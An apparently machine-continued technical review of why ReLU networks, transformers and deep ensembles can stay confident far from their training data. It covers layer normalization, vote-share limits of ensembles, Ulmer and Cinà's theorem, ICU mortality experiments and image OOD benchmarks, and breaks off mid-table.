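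This doesn't contradict the theorem, because changing what an image shows is different from multiplying its pixel values. The paper's theory also restricts inputs to a length of at most 1. In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies every logit by $\alpha$. If a noise image gives a logit difference of 0.5, the confidence is 0.62. Multiplying the image by 14 raises the difference to 7 and the confidence to 0.999. A network can therefore have low confidence on a noise image and high confidence on a much brighter copy of it, which fits the numbers in the table.

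*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the two results apply to different settings. One reason it gives is that softmax outputs can't diverge. That alone doesn't explain the drift to class frequencies, since a probability can still tend to 1 when the logits diverge.

A drift towards class frequencies is only useful as a warning if the classes are balanced. If 90% of the training patients survived, a network whose predictions drift to the class frequencies predicts survival with a confidence of 0.9 for patients unlike any in its training data.

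### Features that have no far away

Ulmer and Cinà note that arguments about limits don't apply to categorical features. For example, a feature that is 1 for patients from the cardiology ward and 0 for everyone else can't be increased indefinitely.

Such a feature can still cause trouble if it was always 0 in training, as it would be if the data included no cardiology patients. The training examples then never changed the weights attached to it, so these weights keep their random starting values unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. The first cardiology patient therefore shifts the logits by an arbitrary amount. This could raise or lower the confidence, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

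### Sigmoid and GELU units

If the last hidden layer consists of sigmoid units, the logits are bounded, so confidence can't tend to 1, but it can still level off at a high value. For example, suppose a network's logit difference is $12s(x)-6$, where $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x=1$ the difference is 2.8 and the confidence is 0.94. As $x$ grows, the difference approaches 6 and the confidence approaches 0.998.

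Rocha and colleagues observed the same kind of overshoot in a network with 64 sigmoid units. They trained it to reproduce $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3, where the largest correct value is 9. Outside this range, the output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. This network predicted a number rather than a class, but a classifier's logit difference can level off above its training values in the same way.

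GELU units, which are common in transformers, behave differently. A GELU multiplies its input $t$ by $\Phi(t)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that the result tends to 0 for large negative $t$ and grows without limit for large positive $t$. The GELU closely follows the ReLU at both ends, giving 2.996 for an input of 3 and −0.004 for an input of −3.

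Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELUs. Their conclusion that confidence tends to 1 does extend, by a short argument. Along a ray, the input to each first-layer unit is an affine function of $\alpha$. If the input rises with $\alpha$, the unit's output approaches the input, and if it falls, the output approaches zero. If the input is constant, so is the output. In every case, the output is affine in $\alpha$ apart from an error that tends to zero. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the logits also have this form, and confidence tends to 1 if one class's logit has a larger final slope than all the others.

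Rocha and colleagues' experiments fit this argument. A GELU network trained on the same $x^2$ task had final slopes of 5.50 to the right and −5.93 to the left. They trained 15 GELU networks of different widths, and the outputs of 14 grew without limit on both sides. In the other, every unit had a positive input weight, so all the units turned off on the left and the output there was constant.

### Layers that normalize

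Many modern networks contain layer norms. A layer norm takes the outputs $h_1,\dots,h_d$ of a layer, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat h_i = \frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

It then usually multiplies each result by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Doubling all the $h_i$ leaves $\hat h_i$ unchanged. The output always lies on a fixed ellipsoid, however large the input is (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*).

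*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* applies this to classifiers. Confidence can tend to 1 only if the largest logit's lead over the others grows without limit, and a layer norm prevents this when everything after it depends only on its output. Batch norm doesn't prevent it, because after training it subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored standard deviation, neither of which depends on the input. This step is affine, so a ReLU network with batch norm is still piecewise affine and the theorem still applies.

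Confidence can be close to 1 even when the logit difference is bounded. Take a layer norm with 768 outputs, without learned weights or constants, followed directly by the final layer. The normalized vector has a length of $\sqrt{768}$, or 27.7. Suppose the final layer's weights for two classes differ by a vector of length 0.876, the smallest difference that Yousefzadeh reports for an image classifier with 768 features. If the normalized vector points along this difference, the logit difference reaches its maximum of 27.7 × 0.876, or 24.3, and the confidence is within three parts in 100 billion of 1. If it points in a random direction, the logit difference is typically about 0.9 and the confidence about 0.7. So the same layer norm can give high or moderate confidence far from the data, depending on the vector's direction.

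The most general result on such networks comes from *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), which analyzes infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. For some training sets, the output of a network without layer norms, averaged over random starting weights, grows without limit away from the data. Adding a single layer norm anywhere in the network keeps this average bounded for every finite training set.

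They also trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on three simple curves. Without a layer norm, the networks' outputs continued in a straight line beyond the data. With one, they quickly leveled off, wherever the layer norm was placed. On proteins larger than any in the training data, predictions explained 31% of the variance without a layer norm and 50% with one.

These results are about predicting numbers, and they don't settle whether a classifier will be confident far from its training data. The theorem's bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so it can far exceed a logit difference of 7, which is enough for a confidence of 0.999. The bound also depends on how training finds its solution. Ziomek and colleagues prove that no single bound covers all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well. They add that a bounded prediction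 can still be wrong.

### Transformers

In a transformer, the input becomes a list of vectors, one for each fragment of text or patch of an image. Each block of the network adds something to these vectors instead of replacing them. After $L$ blocks, the vectors are

$$X_L = X_0 + \Phi_1 + \dots + \Phi_L,$$

where $X_0$ is the list of starting vectors and $\Phi_\ell$ is what block $\ell$ adds. Most transformers apply a layer norm to the vectors before each block uses them.

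Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) explain in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that these internal layer norms don't bound $X_L$, because $X_0$ passes through the sum unchanged. Some recent models, such as Gemma 3, also normalize what each block adds. Kan and colleagues derive a bound for this design, but it still includes a term proportional to the size of $X_0$. Only a final layer norm, right before the output, guarantees a bounded output.

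Naim and colleagues studied the effect in 12-layer transformers. Each prompt contained several points on a polynomial, and the network had to predict the value at a new point. Within the training range, the predictions were almost perfect. As the inputs grew, the predictions settled at one of two fixed values, whatever the polynomial was. When they trained a network without the final layer norm, its predictions were no longer capped, but its errors still rose sharply outside the training range.

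The sum above helps explain the two values. Each block works with normalized vectors, so it can only add a bounded amount. If the starting vector at the position used for the prediction grows with the input, it eventually becomes much larger than everything the blocks have added, and the final layer norm keeps only its direction. The classifier's confidence would then settle at a value that depends only on that direction. With a single number as input, there are only two such directions, one for large positive numbers and one for large negative ones. However, many image transformers make their prediction from an extra vector that doesn't initially depend on the pixels. This starting vector doesn't grow with the input, so what the blocks add to it still affects the prediction.

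Language models don't face inputs that grow without limit, because every fragment of text comes from a fixed vocabulary, but layer norms still affect their confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-2 without layer norms were markedly more overconfident. In the medium-sized model, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. A few units in the original model adjust its overall confidence, but they had no effect once the layer norms were removed. The model learned this adjustment from ordinary text, so it may not lower the model's confidence on unfamiliar text.

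## Work out what averaging several networks changes

Hein and colleagues proved that a single ReLU network's confidence in one class approaches 1 in almost every direction away from the data. An ensemble's averaged confidence does the same only where all its members favor the same class. If one of two members gives class A a probability near 1 and the other gives class B a probability near 1, their average gives each class about 0.5.

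### The average tends to the vote shares

Start at any input $x$ and move in a direction $u$. Leaving aside the rare directions with ties, each member gives one class a probability that tends to 1 and all the others probabilities that tend to 0. The average for class $c$ therefore tends to

$$\bar p_c(x+\alpha u)\;\to\; v_c = \frac{\text{number of members that end up certain of } c}{M},$$

which is the vote share of that class. It makes no difference how quickly each member became certain.

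The usual uncertainty measures then depend only on the vote shares. Predictive entropy tends to the entropy of the shares. Each member's own entropy tends to zero, so mutual information tends to the same value as predictive entropy. Class variance is a third measure, which takes the variance of the members' probabilities for each class and averages it over the classes. It tends to the average of $v_c(1-v_c)$. With five members and two classes, there are only three possible outcomes:

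| Vote | Confidence | Predictive entropy and mutual information (bits) | Class variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.16 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.24 |

When the vote is unanimous, every measure takes its value for complete certainty, so a rule that flags high uncertainty will miss the input.

This can also push the AUROC below 0.5. If every familiar input has a predictive entropy strictly between 0 and 0.72 bits, a far-away input ranks above all of them when the members disagree and below all of them when they agree. The AUROC is then the share of far-away inputs on which the members disagree, so an ensemble whose members agree on 78% of far-away inputs has an AUROC of 0.22.

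Closer to the data, the measures still differ. If one member gives class A a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.99, both choose A, but the mutual information is 0.24 bits. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) describes another measure of epistemic uncertainty that is zero whenever the members' top classes agree. In its benchmarks, mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images more reliably. This advantage disappears far from the data, because both members' probabilities tend to 1.

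The number of members also limits how much disagreement can add to the entropy. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, show that the limit is $\log M$ for $M$ members, or 2.32 bits for five. They argue that inputs with different degrees of unfamiliarity can therefore get similar scores. With two classes the limit has no effect, because the entropy can't exceed 1 bit. With ten classes the entropy could reach 3.32 bits, but five members that are each certain of a different class reach only 2.32. However, a detector only has to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and 2.32 bits of mutual information would normally be enough for that. A more serious failure, which Aldomà and colleagues also describe, occurs when all the members extrapolate confidently and wrongly and the entropy is low. If each member is certain of its answer, this happens when they all choose the same class.

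Some networks' probabilities never approach 0 or 1, for example because a final layer norm bounds their logits. If the members' probabilities level off, the ensemble's probability levels off at the average of their limits.

### Five linear classifiers in the plane

A small example shows how much of the space averaging can affect. Take five linear classifiers on the plane, with

$$z_A - z_B = 4\, n_m\cdot x.$$

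Here $n_m$ is the member's normal, a unit vector perpendicular to its decision boundary. The logit difference is therefore 4 times the distance from the boundary, positive on A's side and negative on B's. All five boundaries pass through the origin, and their normals point at −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 degrees.

A confidence of 95% requires a logit difference of ln 19, or 2.94, which a single member reaches at a distance of 0.736 from its boundary. Its confidence is below 95% only in a strip 1.47 wide, which covers about 0.9% of a disc of radius 100 around the origin.

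For the ensemble, we need to count votes. A member chooses A in every direction within 90 degrees of its normal. The table gives the results by the angle between the direction and 0 degrees, on either side:

| Angle from 0 degrees | Votes for A | Limiting confidence | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 70 | 5 | 1 | 38.9% |
| 70 to 80 | 4 | 0.8 | 5.6% |
| 80 to 90 | 3 | 0.6 | 5.6% |
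| 90 to 100 | 2 | 0.6 | 5.6% |
| 100 to 110 | 1 | 0.8 | 5.6% |
| 110 to 180 | 0 | 1 | 38.9% |

The members disagree in two wedges, each 40 degrees wide. Together these cover 80 of 360 degrees, or 22% of directions. In the other 78%, the ensemble's confidence tends to 1, like a single network's.

Averaging clearly helps here, raising the share of the disc of radius 100 with less than 95% confidence from 0.9% to about 23%. The gain increases with distance because a strip of constant width takes up a shrinking share of a larger disc, while a wedge always takes up the same share. The gain also depends on the user's threshold. A rule that flags confidence below 0.75 would catch only the directions with a three-to-two vote, which are 11% of the total.

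Adding members widens the wedges only if their normals lie outside the current spread. An ensemble of 41 members, with normals at every whole degree from −20 to 20, disagrees in exactly the same 80 degrees. The region below 95% confidence even shrinks slightly, to 72 degrees or 20% of directions, because the average stays above 0.95 when only one or two of the 41 members disagree with the rest.

### Does averaging only enlarge the unsure areas?

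Ulmer and colleagues attribute the larger low-confidence areas to the overlap of slightly different decision boundaries, and the wedges fit this description. But averaging can also raise confidence at points where a single member's is low, so their statement that it can only enlarge these areas is not quite right. An example is the member with its normal at 20 degrees, far out where the other four give B a probability of almost 1. If this member gives B a probability of 0.75, the average is (4 + 0.75) / 5, or 0.95. At distances between 0.28 and 0.74 on B's side of its boundary, this member's confidence is therefore below 95% while the ensemble's is above 95%.

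Averaging can even remove all of the members' low-confidence areas. Suppose each of 21 networks has a confidence of 0.6 in one small area of its own, where the other 20 give the same class 0.99. The average confidence there is 0.971, so a threshold of 0.95 flags none of the 21 areas.

An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average of its members' confidences. This is because the ensemble's confidence is the average probability that the members give the ensemble's top class, and no member gives that class more than its own highest probability.

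### Linear classifiers must agree somewhere

A wider spread of normals can help only so much, because linear classifiers that all classify the training data correctly must agree in some directions.

Write each member's logit difference as $f_m(x) = w_m\cdot x + b_m$, which is positive where the member chooses A. Let $a$ be a training point of class A and $b$ one of class B, and suppose that every member classifies both correctly. Then $f_m(a) > 0 > f_m(b)$, and subtracting gives

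$$w_m\cdot(a-b) > 0.$$

Now start at any input $x$ and move in the direction from $b$ to $a$:

$$f_m\big(x+\alpha(a-b)\big) = f_m(x) + \alpha\, w_m\cdot(a-b).$$

The last term grows without limit for every member, so each member's predicted probability of A approaches 1. In the opposite direction, each member's predicted probability of B approaches 1. This holds for any number of members, however much they differ and however they were trained.

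The members don't need to separate the data perfectly either. If they all classify just one A point and one B point correctly, there are two directions in which they are guaranteed to be falsely certain. If they classify all the data correctly, they agree along the direction from any B point to any A point. They also agree along any positively weighted sum of these directions, since the dot products stay positive, so the directions form a cone.

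The width of the cone depends on the data. Suppose the two classes fill discs of radius 1 whose centers are 4 apart. The directions from a B point to an A point then reach 30 degrees to either side of the line through the centers, because the sine of the largest angle is 2/4. This cone and its opposite together cover 120 of 360 degrees, so even an ensemble of every line that separates the discs would be certain in a third of all directions. With the centers 10 apart, the figure drops to 13%, because the wider gap allows more separating lines, and they disagree in more directions.

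Real inputs might also lie in these directions. Moving from B towards A and beyond exaggerates the differences between the two classes. For example, if patients who died had higher heart rates and lower blood pressure than survivors, a record with an even higher heart rate and even lower blood pressure would get a unanimous and confident prediction of death. That prediction might well be correct, but if the record came from a faulty monitor, the ensemble would not flag it.

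The members of an ensemble of linear classifiers usually differ much less than the data allow. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution. Five runs with different random starts therefore produce five nearly identical members, and their average is no better than one of them.

### What diversity buys in many dimensions

In two dimensions, members have little room to differ. With hundreds of features, even hundreds of members can have normals that are all 60 degrees apart from each other. How often will $K$ such members all agree in a random direction?

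A member's vote depends only on the sign of its slope, $w_m\cdot u$. For a random direction, the slopes of the members behave like normally distributed numbers, and the correlation between any two of them is the cosine of the angle between their normals. At 60 degrees the correlation is 1/2. We can produce numbers with this correlation by drawing $K+1$ independent standard normal values $Y_0, Y_1,\dots,Y_K$ and taking

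$$Y_1-Y_0,\quad Y_2-Y_0,\quad \dots,\quad Y_K-Y_0.$$

All of these are positive if $Y_0$ is the smallest of the $K+1$ values and negative if it is the largest, and each case has probability $1/(K+1)$. So the members all agree in $2/(K+1)$ of directions, which is a third for five members and just under a tenth for 20.

Unanimity therefore disappears as the ensemble grows, but the ensemble remains highly confident in some directions. Since $Y_0$ is equally likely to have any rank, every number of votes for A from 0 to $K$ is equally likely. With infinitely many members, the vote share for A is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In 10% of directions, it lies above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the ensemble's confidence still exceeds 95%.

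For other angles we need a formula that Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, use to study how often equally correlated normal variables are all positive. It implies that, for a correlation $\rho$, the vote share of infinitely many members is

$$v_A=\Phi\!\left(Z\sqrt{\tfrac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal number that depends on the direction, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the GELU. At a correlation of 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, the square root is 3. The vote share passes 0.95 when $3Z$ exceeds 1.645, so $Z$ has to be above 0.548. Together with the same case for class B, this happens in 58% of directions.

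The table gives the share of directions in which the limiting confidence is above 95%. The average of five networks exceeds 95% only if all five predict the same class.

| Angle between normals | Correlation | Five members | Infinitely many members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 6% | 0% |
| 76° | 0.25 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 33% | 10% |
| 26° | 0.9 | 71% | 58% |
| 8° | 0.99 | 91% | 87% |

Adding members helps a lot when their normals are far apart and very little when they are close together. Pinasco and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the chance that all $K$ slopes are positive shrinks like $K^{1-1/\rho}$. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, doubling the number of members halves that chance. At 0.9, halving it takes about 512 times as many members. If an ensemble of five still agrees in most places without data, increasing the angles between the members' normals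 will reduce that agreement more than training another five.

These percentages are for directions picked at random, but real shifts aren't random. For example, every member predicts A along the average of the normals, at any angle below 90 degrees. The proof for linear classifiers gives the same kind of direction, which exists however diverse the correct linear members are.

The same reasoning applies to an infinite ensemble whose weights vary around those of one trained network. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that averaging over a Gaussian spread of weights can still leave the ensemble overconfident, though less so than the single network. Suppose the members' final slopes in some direction have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Then 84% of the slopes are positive, and the confidence tends to 0.84 instead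 of 1. With a mean of 2, it tends to 0.977. The spread keeps the ensemble from becoming certain, but the confidence is low only where the spread is large compared with the mean.

### Bent boundaries can do better

The proof that linear members must agree doesn't apply to neural networks, because they aren't linear. A network can be right about both $a$ and $b$ and still change its prediction beyond $a$.

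In the one-input network above, the logit difference was $4x$ up to $x = 1.5$, where another unit changed the slope by a coefficient that the training data didn't determine. Five copies with coefficients of −2, −3, −5, −6 and −7 give identical outputs at both training points, but their final slopes are 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3. Far to the right, three members give B a probability near 1 and two give A a probability near 1, so the ensemble's confidence tends to 0.6. Linear members that fit the training data would all predict A there, because A's data lies to the right of B's.

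Bends can even solve the problem completely. The earlier three-unit network has a logit difference $h(x,y)$ that is positive only inside a hexagon around the origin. It equals 1 at the origin and −9 at (10, 0) and (−10, 0). Suppose A's data are at (0, 0) and B's at (10, 0). The first network has a logit difference of $4h(x,y)$, so it assigns a hexagon around A's data to A and everything else to B. The second has a logit difference of $-4h(x-10,y)$, so it assigns a hexagon around B's data to B and everything else to A.

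At (0, 0) the differences are 4 and 36, and at (10, 0) they are −36 and −4, so both networks classify all the data correctly, and their average has a confidence of 0.991 on it. In every direction away from the data, the first network's probability for B tends to 1, as does the second's for A. The average's confidence therefore tends to 0.5 and the mutual information to its maximum of 1 bit, which no number of linear networks can achieve in every direction.

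Plain averaging can therefore remove the confident areas far from the data. But the usual training objective doesn't favor a pair of networks that achieves this over two networks that both assign the outside to B. The construction also needs more hidden units than inputs, and the hospital networks of 2020 didn't have that many.

### Or worse

Bends help only if they differ enough between members. Suppose the coefficient in the one-input example keeps a random starting value with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A member turns towards B only if its coefficient is below −4, which has probability 2.3%. In 89% of ensembles, all five members would then give A a probability approaching 1, even though their coefficients differ.

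The members' outputs can also bend in the same way, since the networks have the same architecture and are trained on the same data. The outputs might all shift towards B beyond A's data, and the ensemble would then predict B with near-total confidence in a direction where every correct linear classifier predicts A.

*Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (Inoue, 2019) gives evidence that separately trained networks share confident mistakes. Inoue trained two copies of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, that differed only in their random numbers, and sorted 50,000 ImageNet validation images by the first network's confidence. Among the 5,000 most confident predictions, the first network made 43 mistakes, and the second gave the same wrong class on all 43. Among the next 5,000, the two networks differed on only 3 of 139 mistakes. Averaging mostly reduced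 errors on images where the first network had low confidence.

Inoue attributes this to boundaries that both networks miss. For example, a small pocket of class A may lie inside B's region. If the architecture can't represent the pocket, or the training data include too few examples from it, a second network will probably miss it too, and both will confidently predict B there. Averaging corrects random errors in the position of a boundary that the networks have learned, but it can't add a boundary that none of them has learned.

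These images resembled the training data, and some of the 43 may have been mislabeled. The result is still evidence against the idea that random starts alone will make ensemble members disagree wherever they are wrong.

### The theorem of Ulmer and Cinà

Ulmer and Cinà extend their analysis of a single growing feature to groups of ReLU networks. In Theorem 1, they conclude that confidence, class variance, predictive entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values if none of the slopes in the networks' final linear regions is zero.

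The proof uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input affects the output. The first step is to argue that each member's probabilities become insensitive to small changes in the input. The average's gradient can't be longer than the average length of the members' gradients, so the average becomes insensitive too. The last step extends this insensitivity to each uncertainty measure.

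The conclusion is correct even without the assumption about slopes. Every logit is eventually affine along the line, so the classes with the largest slope end up sharing all the probability, in proportions that depend on their constant terms. Each member's probabilities therefore converge, even if some slopes are zero. The uncertainty measures also converge because they are continuous functions of these probabilities.

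The step about gradients, however, fails when two classes have the same slope for the growing feature. For example, the logits $2x_1+x_2$ for class A and $2x_1+3x_2$ for class B have no zero slopes. As $x_1$ grows with $x_2$ fixed, their difference stays at $-2x_2$, so the probabilities don't change. But the probabilities still respond to changes in $x_2$, however large $x_1$ is. Exact ties like this should be rare in trained networks, so the mistake has little practical effect.

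A more important problem is Ulmer and Cinà's conclusion from the theorem that these methods can't reliably detect OOD inputs. They reason that a fixed level of certainty carries over from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones, but a fixed level of uncertainty can be high. The theorem applies to both the five linear classifiers and the pair of hexagon networks. Where the five classifiers vote three to two, the predictive entropy settles at 0.971 bits, and a detector would flag every far-away input in that wedge. For the hexagon networks, the uncertainty settles at its maximum in every direction.

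Users only need a detector's uncertainty to rise and then stay high as inputs move away from the data, although Ulmer and Cinà expect a reliable detector's uncertainty to keep rising. Uncertainty that levels off at a high value can't distinguish a heart rate of 10,000 from one of 100,000, but it can be used to flag both.

A single network's uncertainty almost always settles at the wrong fixed level. For an ensemble to fail, its members must also agree, and the theorem doesn't establish that they do. The paper doesn't determine how the fixed level depends on the members' diversity, though it says that detection could in theory succeed when they are diverse. Leaving ties aside, the members' final vote shares determine the level at which the uncertainty settles.

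The theorem also doesn't carry over easily to transformers. Ulmer points out that the argument about slopes becomes much harder with attention layers.

### The half-moon plots

Ulmer and Cinà illustrate the theorem on a toy dataset in the plane, with two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons and 500 training points. They plot the uncertainty of several kinds of model across the plane:

- MC dropout runs one network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off and averages the results.
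- The ordinary ensemble has members with three layers of 25 units each.
- The anchored ensemble adds a penalty that keeps each member near its own random set of weights.

Measured by predictive entropy, a single network had a narrow band of uncertainty along its decision boundary. The band was more blurred for the ordinary ensemble and much larger for the anchored one, although areas of constant certainty remained. We would expect this from the wedges in the linear example as the members become more diverse. Class variance differed noticeably across the plane only for the anchored ensemble.

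With mutual information as the uncertainty measure, the models were most certain around the training data, but a band of high certainty also extended into areas without data. This band was smaller for the ordinary ensemble than for MC dropout, and the anchored ensemble removed it almost completely. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that the versions of a network produced by dropout stay close to one solution, while the members of an ensemble often reach several different ones.

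The paper's plots suggest that the result depends heavily on diversity, which fits the vote-share limit better than a general conclusion that these methods fail. But the plots are weak evidence, because the paper doesn't measure how large the confident areas are. Its main figure also shows class variance for the ordinary ensemble but mutual information for the other two, so the panels can't be compared directly.

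The plots of mutual information also have a problem, because the appendix gives their color scale as 4 to 5, but mutual information can't exceed 1 bit with two classes. Either the scale is a misprint or the plots show some other quantity, so other experiments need to confirm the anchored ensemble's near-perfect result.

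## Test the ensemble on data unlike its training data

An ensemble of ReLU networks flags an input far from its training data only if its members disagree there, and we can't determine from theory how often trained members disagree. The hospital study supporting the claim about open regions tested this on patient records, and later benchmarks tested it on images.

### Predicting deaths in intensive care

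Ulmer and colleagues trained models to predict, from the first 48 hours of intensive care, whether a patient would die in hospital. They used records of 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, which covers a single Boston hospital, and 38,072 stays from eICU, which covers many American hospitals. Mortality was 13.2% in the MIMIC-III stays and 12.5% in the eICU stays.

Eight of the ten models were discriminators: logistic regression, a ReLU network, the same network with an adjusted temperature, MC dropout, an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with each member trained on its own resample of the data, an anchored ensemble, and Bayes by Backprop. Bayes by Backprop is a Bayesian neural network that learns a mean and a spread for every weight, then draws several sets of weights and averages their predictions.

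The other two were density models, which describe how the records are distributed without using mortality. Probabilistic PCA fits a bell-shaped distribution aligned with the directions in which the records vary most, and flags records with a low probability under that distribution. An autoencoder compresses each record to 15 numbers, reconstructs it from them, and flags records with a large reconstruction error.

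This table shows how well some of the discriminators predicted which patients died. Here the AUROC is the chance that a patient who died got a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

| Model | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.847 | 0.842 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| MC dropout | 0.849 | 0.844 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.837 | 0.832 |
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.823 |
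| Bayes by Backprop | 0.628 | 0.611 |

### One corrupted feature

To imitate corrupted data, Ulmer and colleagues picked one of the 588 features at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set. They used AUROC to measure how well each model's uncertainty separated the altered records from the originals, and averaged it over 100 features per factor.

A useful detector should do better as the factor grows. But for most discriminators, including the ordinary ensemble and the one with resampled data, the AUROC fell to far below 0.5. This happened on both datasets and with every measure of uncertainty.

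Unanimous votes would produce this result. For a patient with a 13% risk of dying, the predictive entropy is 0.56 bits. It drops to almost zero if an enormous heart rate makes every ensemble member give the same near-certain prediction.

Missing values can't explain the low scores. Ulmer and colleagues standardized the features and replaced missing values with the mean, which is zero after standardization. If they multiplied the standardized values, the filled-in ones stayed at zero, so those records didn't change. That would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but not below it.

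The two density models, the anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop did not show this decline. Probabilistic PCA was very unlikely to show it, because its log-probability falls with the square of the distance from the average record. But a much simpler check, such as rejecting any heart rate above 300, would also catch most of these errors.

### A network that had barely learned the task

Bayes by Backprop passed this test although it predicted mortality poorly. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its diversity came from underfitting, since they struggled to get the model to converge even after trying 60 settings per dataset.

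The sampled networks' final slopes for the growing feature show how this could happen. Training that fits the data well tends to move the mean slope away from zero or narrow the spread, and either change raises the averaged confidence far from the data. If training fails and the slopes have a mean of only 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, that confidence approaches 0.58. The networks then disagree about extreme records because they have learned little about how the feature affects mortality.

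An ensemble of untrained networks could also pass this test when it is scored by disagreement. With small starting weights, the networks' logits would be close to zero on ordinary records, so they would all give probabilities near 0.5. On extreme records their logits would be large with random signs, so some networks would give probabilities near 0 and others near 1. Detection scores are therefore meaningful only alongside a model's accuracy on its actual task.

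The anchored ensemble is better evidence that diversity can help, because its mortality AUROC was only 0.010 and 0.015 lower than the ordinary ensemble's.

### Unfamiliar patients

A multiplied feature is easy to describe but may not resemble the patients that a hospital will actually meet. So Ulmer and colleagues also removed whole groups from the training data, retrained the models and tested whether they were more uncertain about the missing group. The groups were based on sex, ethnicity, type of admission and four diagnoses, such as epilepsy and renal failure. For MIMIC-III there was also a group of newborns. (The paper says that it only selected patients aged 18 or over, so the newborns must have come from outside the main cohort.)

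The models detected the newborns but failed on the other groups. Even the density models failed, though on some groups they did less badly than the discriminators.

Ulmer and colleagues point out that the newborns differed from the training data on more features than any other group. They counted a feature as different if a test of the means gave $p<0.01$, which was true of 70% of features for newborns. In eICU, however, elective (planned) admissions differed on 81% of features and still went undetected. The count is a poor measure of how separable two groups are, because large samples make tiny differences statistically significant. With 5,000 patients in one group and 25,000 in the other, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is enough to reach $p<0.01$. A normally distributed feature with that difference would separate the groups with an AUROC of only 0.51.

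Patients with elective admissions usually have a lower risk of dying, and predictions of low risk have low entropy. The entropy is 0.29 bits at a risk of 5%, compared with 0.88 bits at 30%. A mortality model can therefore assign lower uncertainty to an unfamiliar group of low-risk patients than to familiar patients, even if every predicted risk is correct.

Failing to detect an unfamiliar group does little harm if the predictions for it are still good. In the MIMIC-III experiments, the ordinary networks and ensembles kept a mortality AUROC of about 0.8 or higher on most groups. Emergency admissions are more worrying, because the AUROC was about 0.74 and detection was hardly better than guessing. But this group made up 87% of the data, so removing it left few patients to train on, which probably explains part of the drop. On newborns the same models scored about 0.35, which is worse than guessing,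 but they did detect this group as unfamiliar, so the warning came where users most needed it.

Finally, Ulmer and colleagues trained models on one collection of records and tested them on the other, then did the reverse. The two collections barely overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, and the density models were the best at telling them apart in both directions. Bayes by Backprop and the anchored ensemble did well in only one direction. Ordinary networks and ensembles mostly failed to detect the change, but their mortality AUROC was 0.87 in both directions, slightly higher than on their own test sets. A warning that the patients came from a different collection would therefore have been correct, but it would not have meant that these models ranked the patients' risks badly.

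### Ensembles on images

The early evidence on images favored ensembles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the ensembles' probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared several methods on increasingly distorted data and found that ensembles were less overconfident than the alternatives. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard but add that the advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated.

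*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with networks trained on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds. With photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs, ensembling improved the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.924. On heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 32 to 21 percentage points, so the ensemble's probabilities were still far from correct.

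They also tested BatchEnsemble, which uses fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. Its AUROC was 0.888, no better than a single network's, and its members hardly disagreed. Running several predictions through nearly the same weights doesn't provide the benefit of training networks separately.

### Averaging helps more than disagreement

The usual explanation for these gains is that ensemble members disagree about unfamiliar images. Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this explanation in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using five networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Their nine out-of-distribution datasets ranged from photographs of similar classes to medical images and noise.

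They compared the usual scores with one called energy:

$$U(x) = -\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Energy uses the size of the logits, which the softmax function discards. Logits of 3 and −1 give the same confidence as logits of 103 and 99, but the first pair has an energy of −3.02 and the second has an energy of −103.02. The pair with smaller logits counts as more uncertain.

The table shows averages over the nine datasets. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted by a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better.

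| Score | One network, AUROC | One network, FPR95 | Ensemble, AUROC | Ensemble, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.845 | 66.6% | 0.867 | 63.5% |
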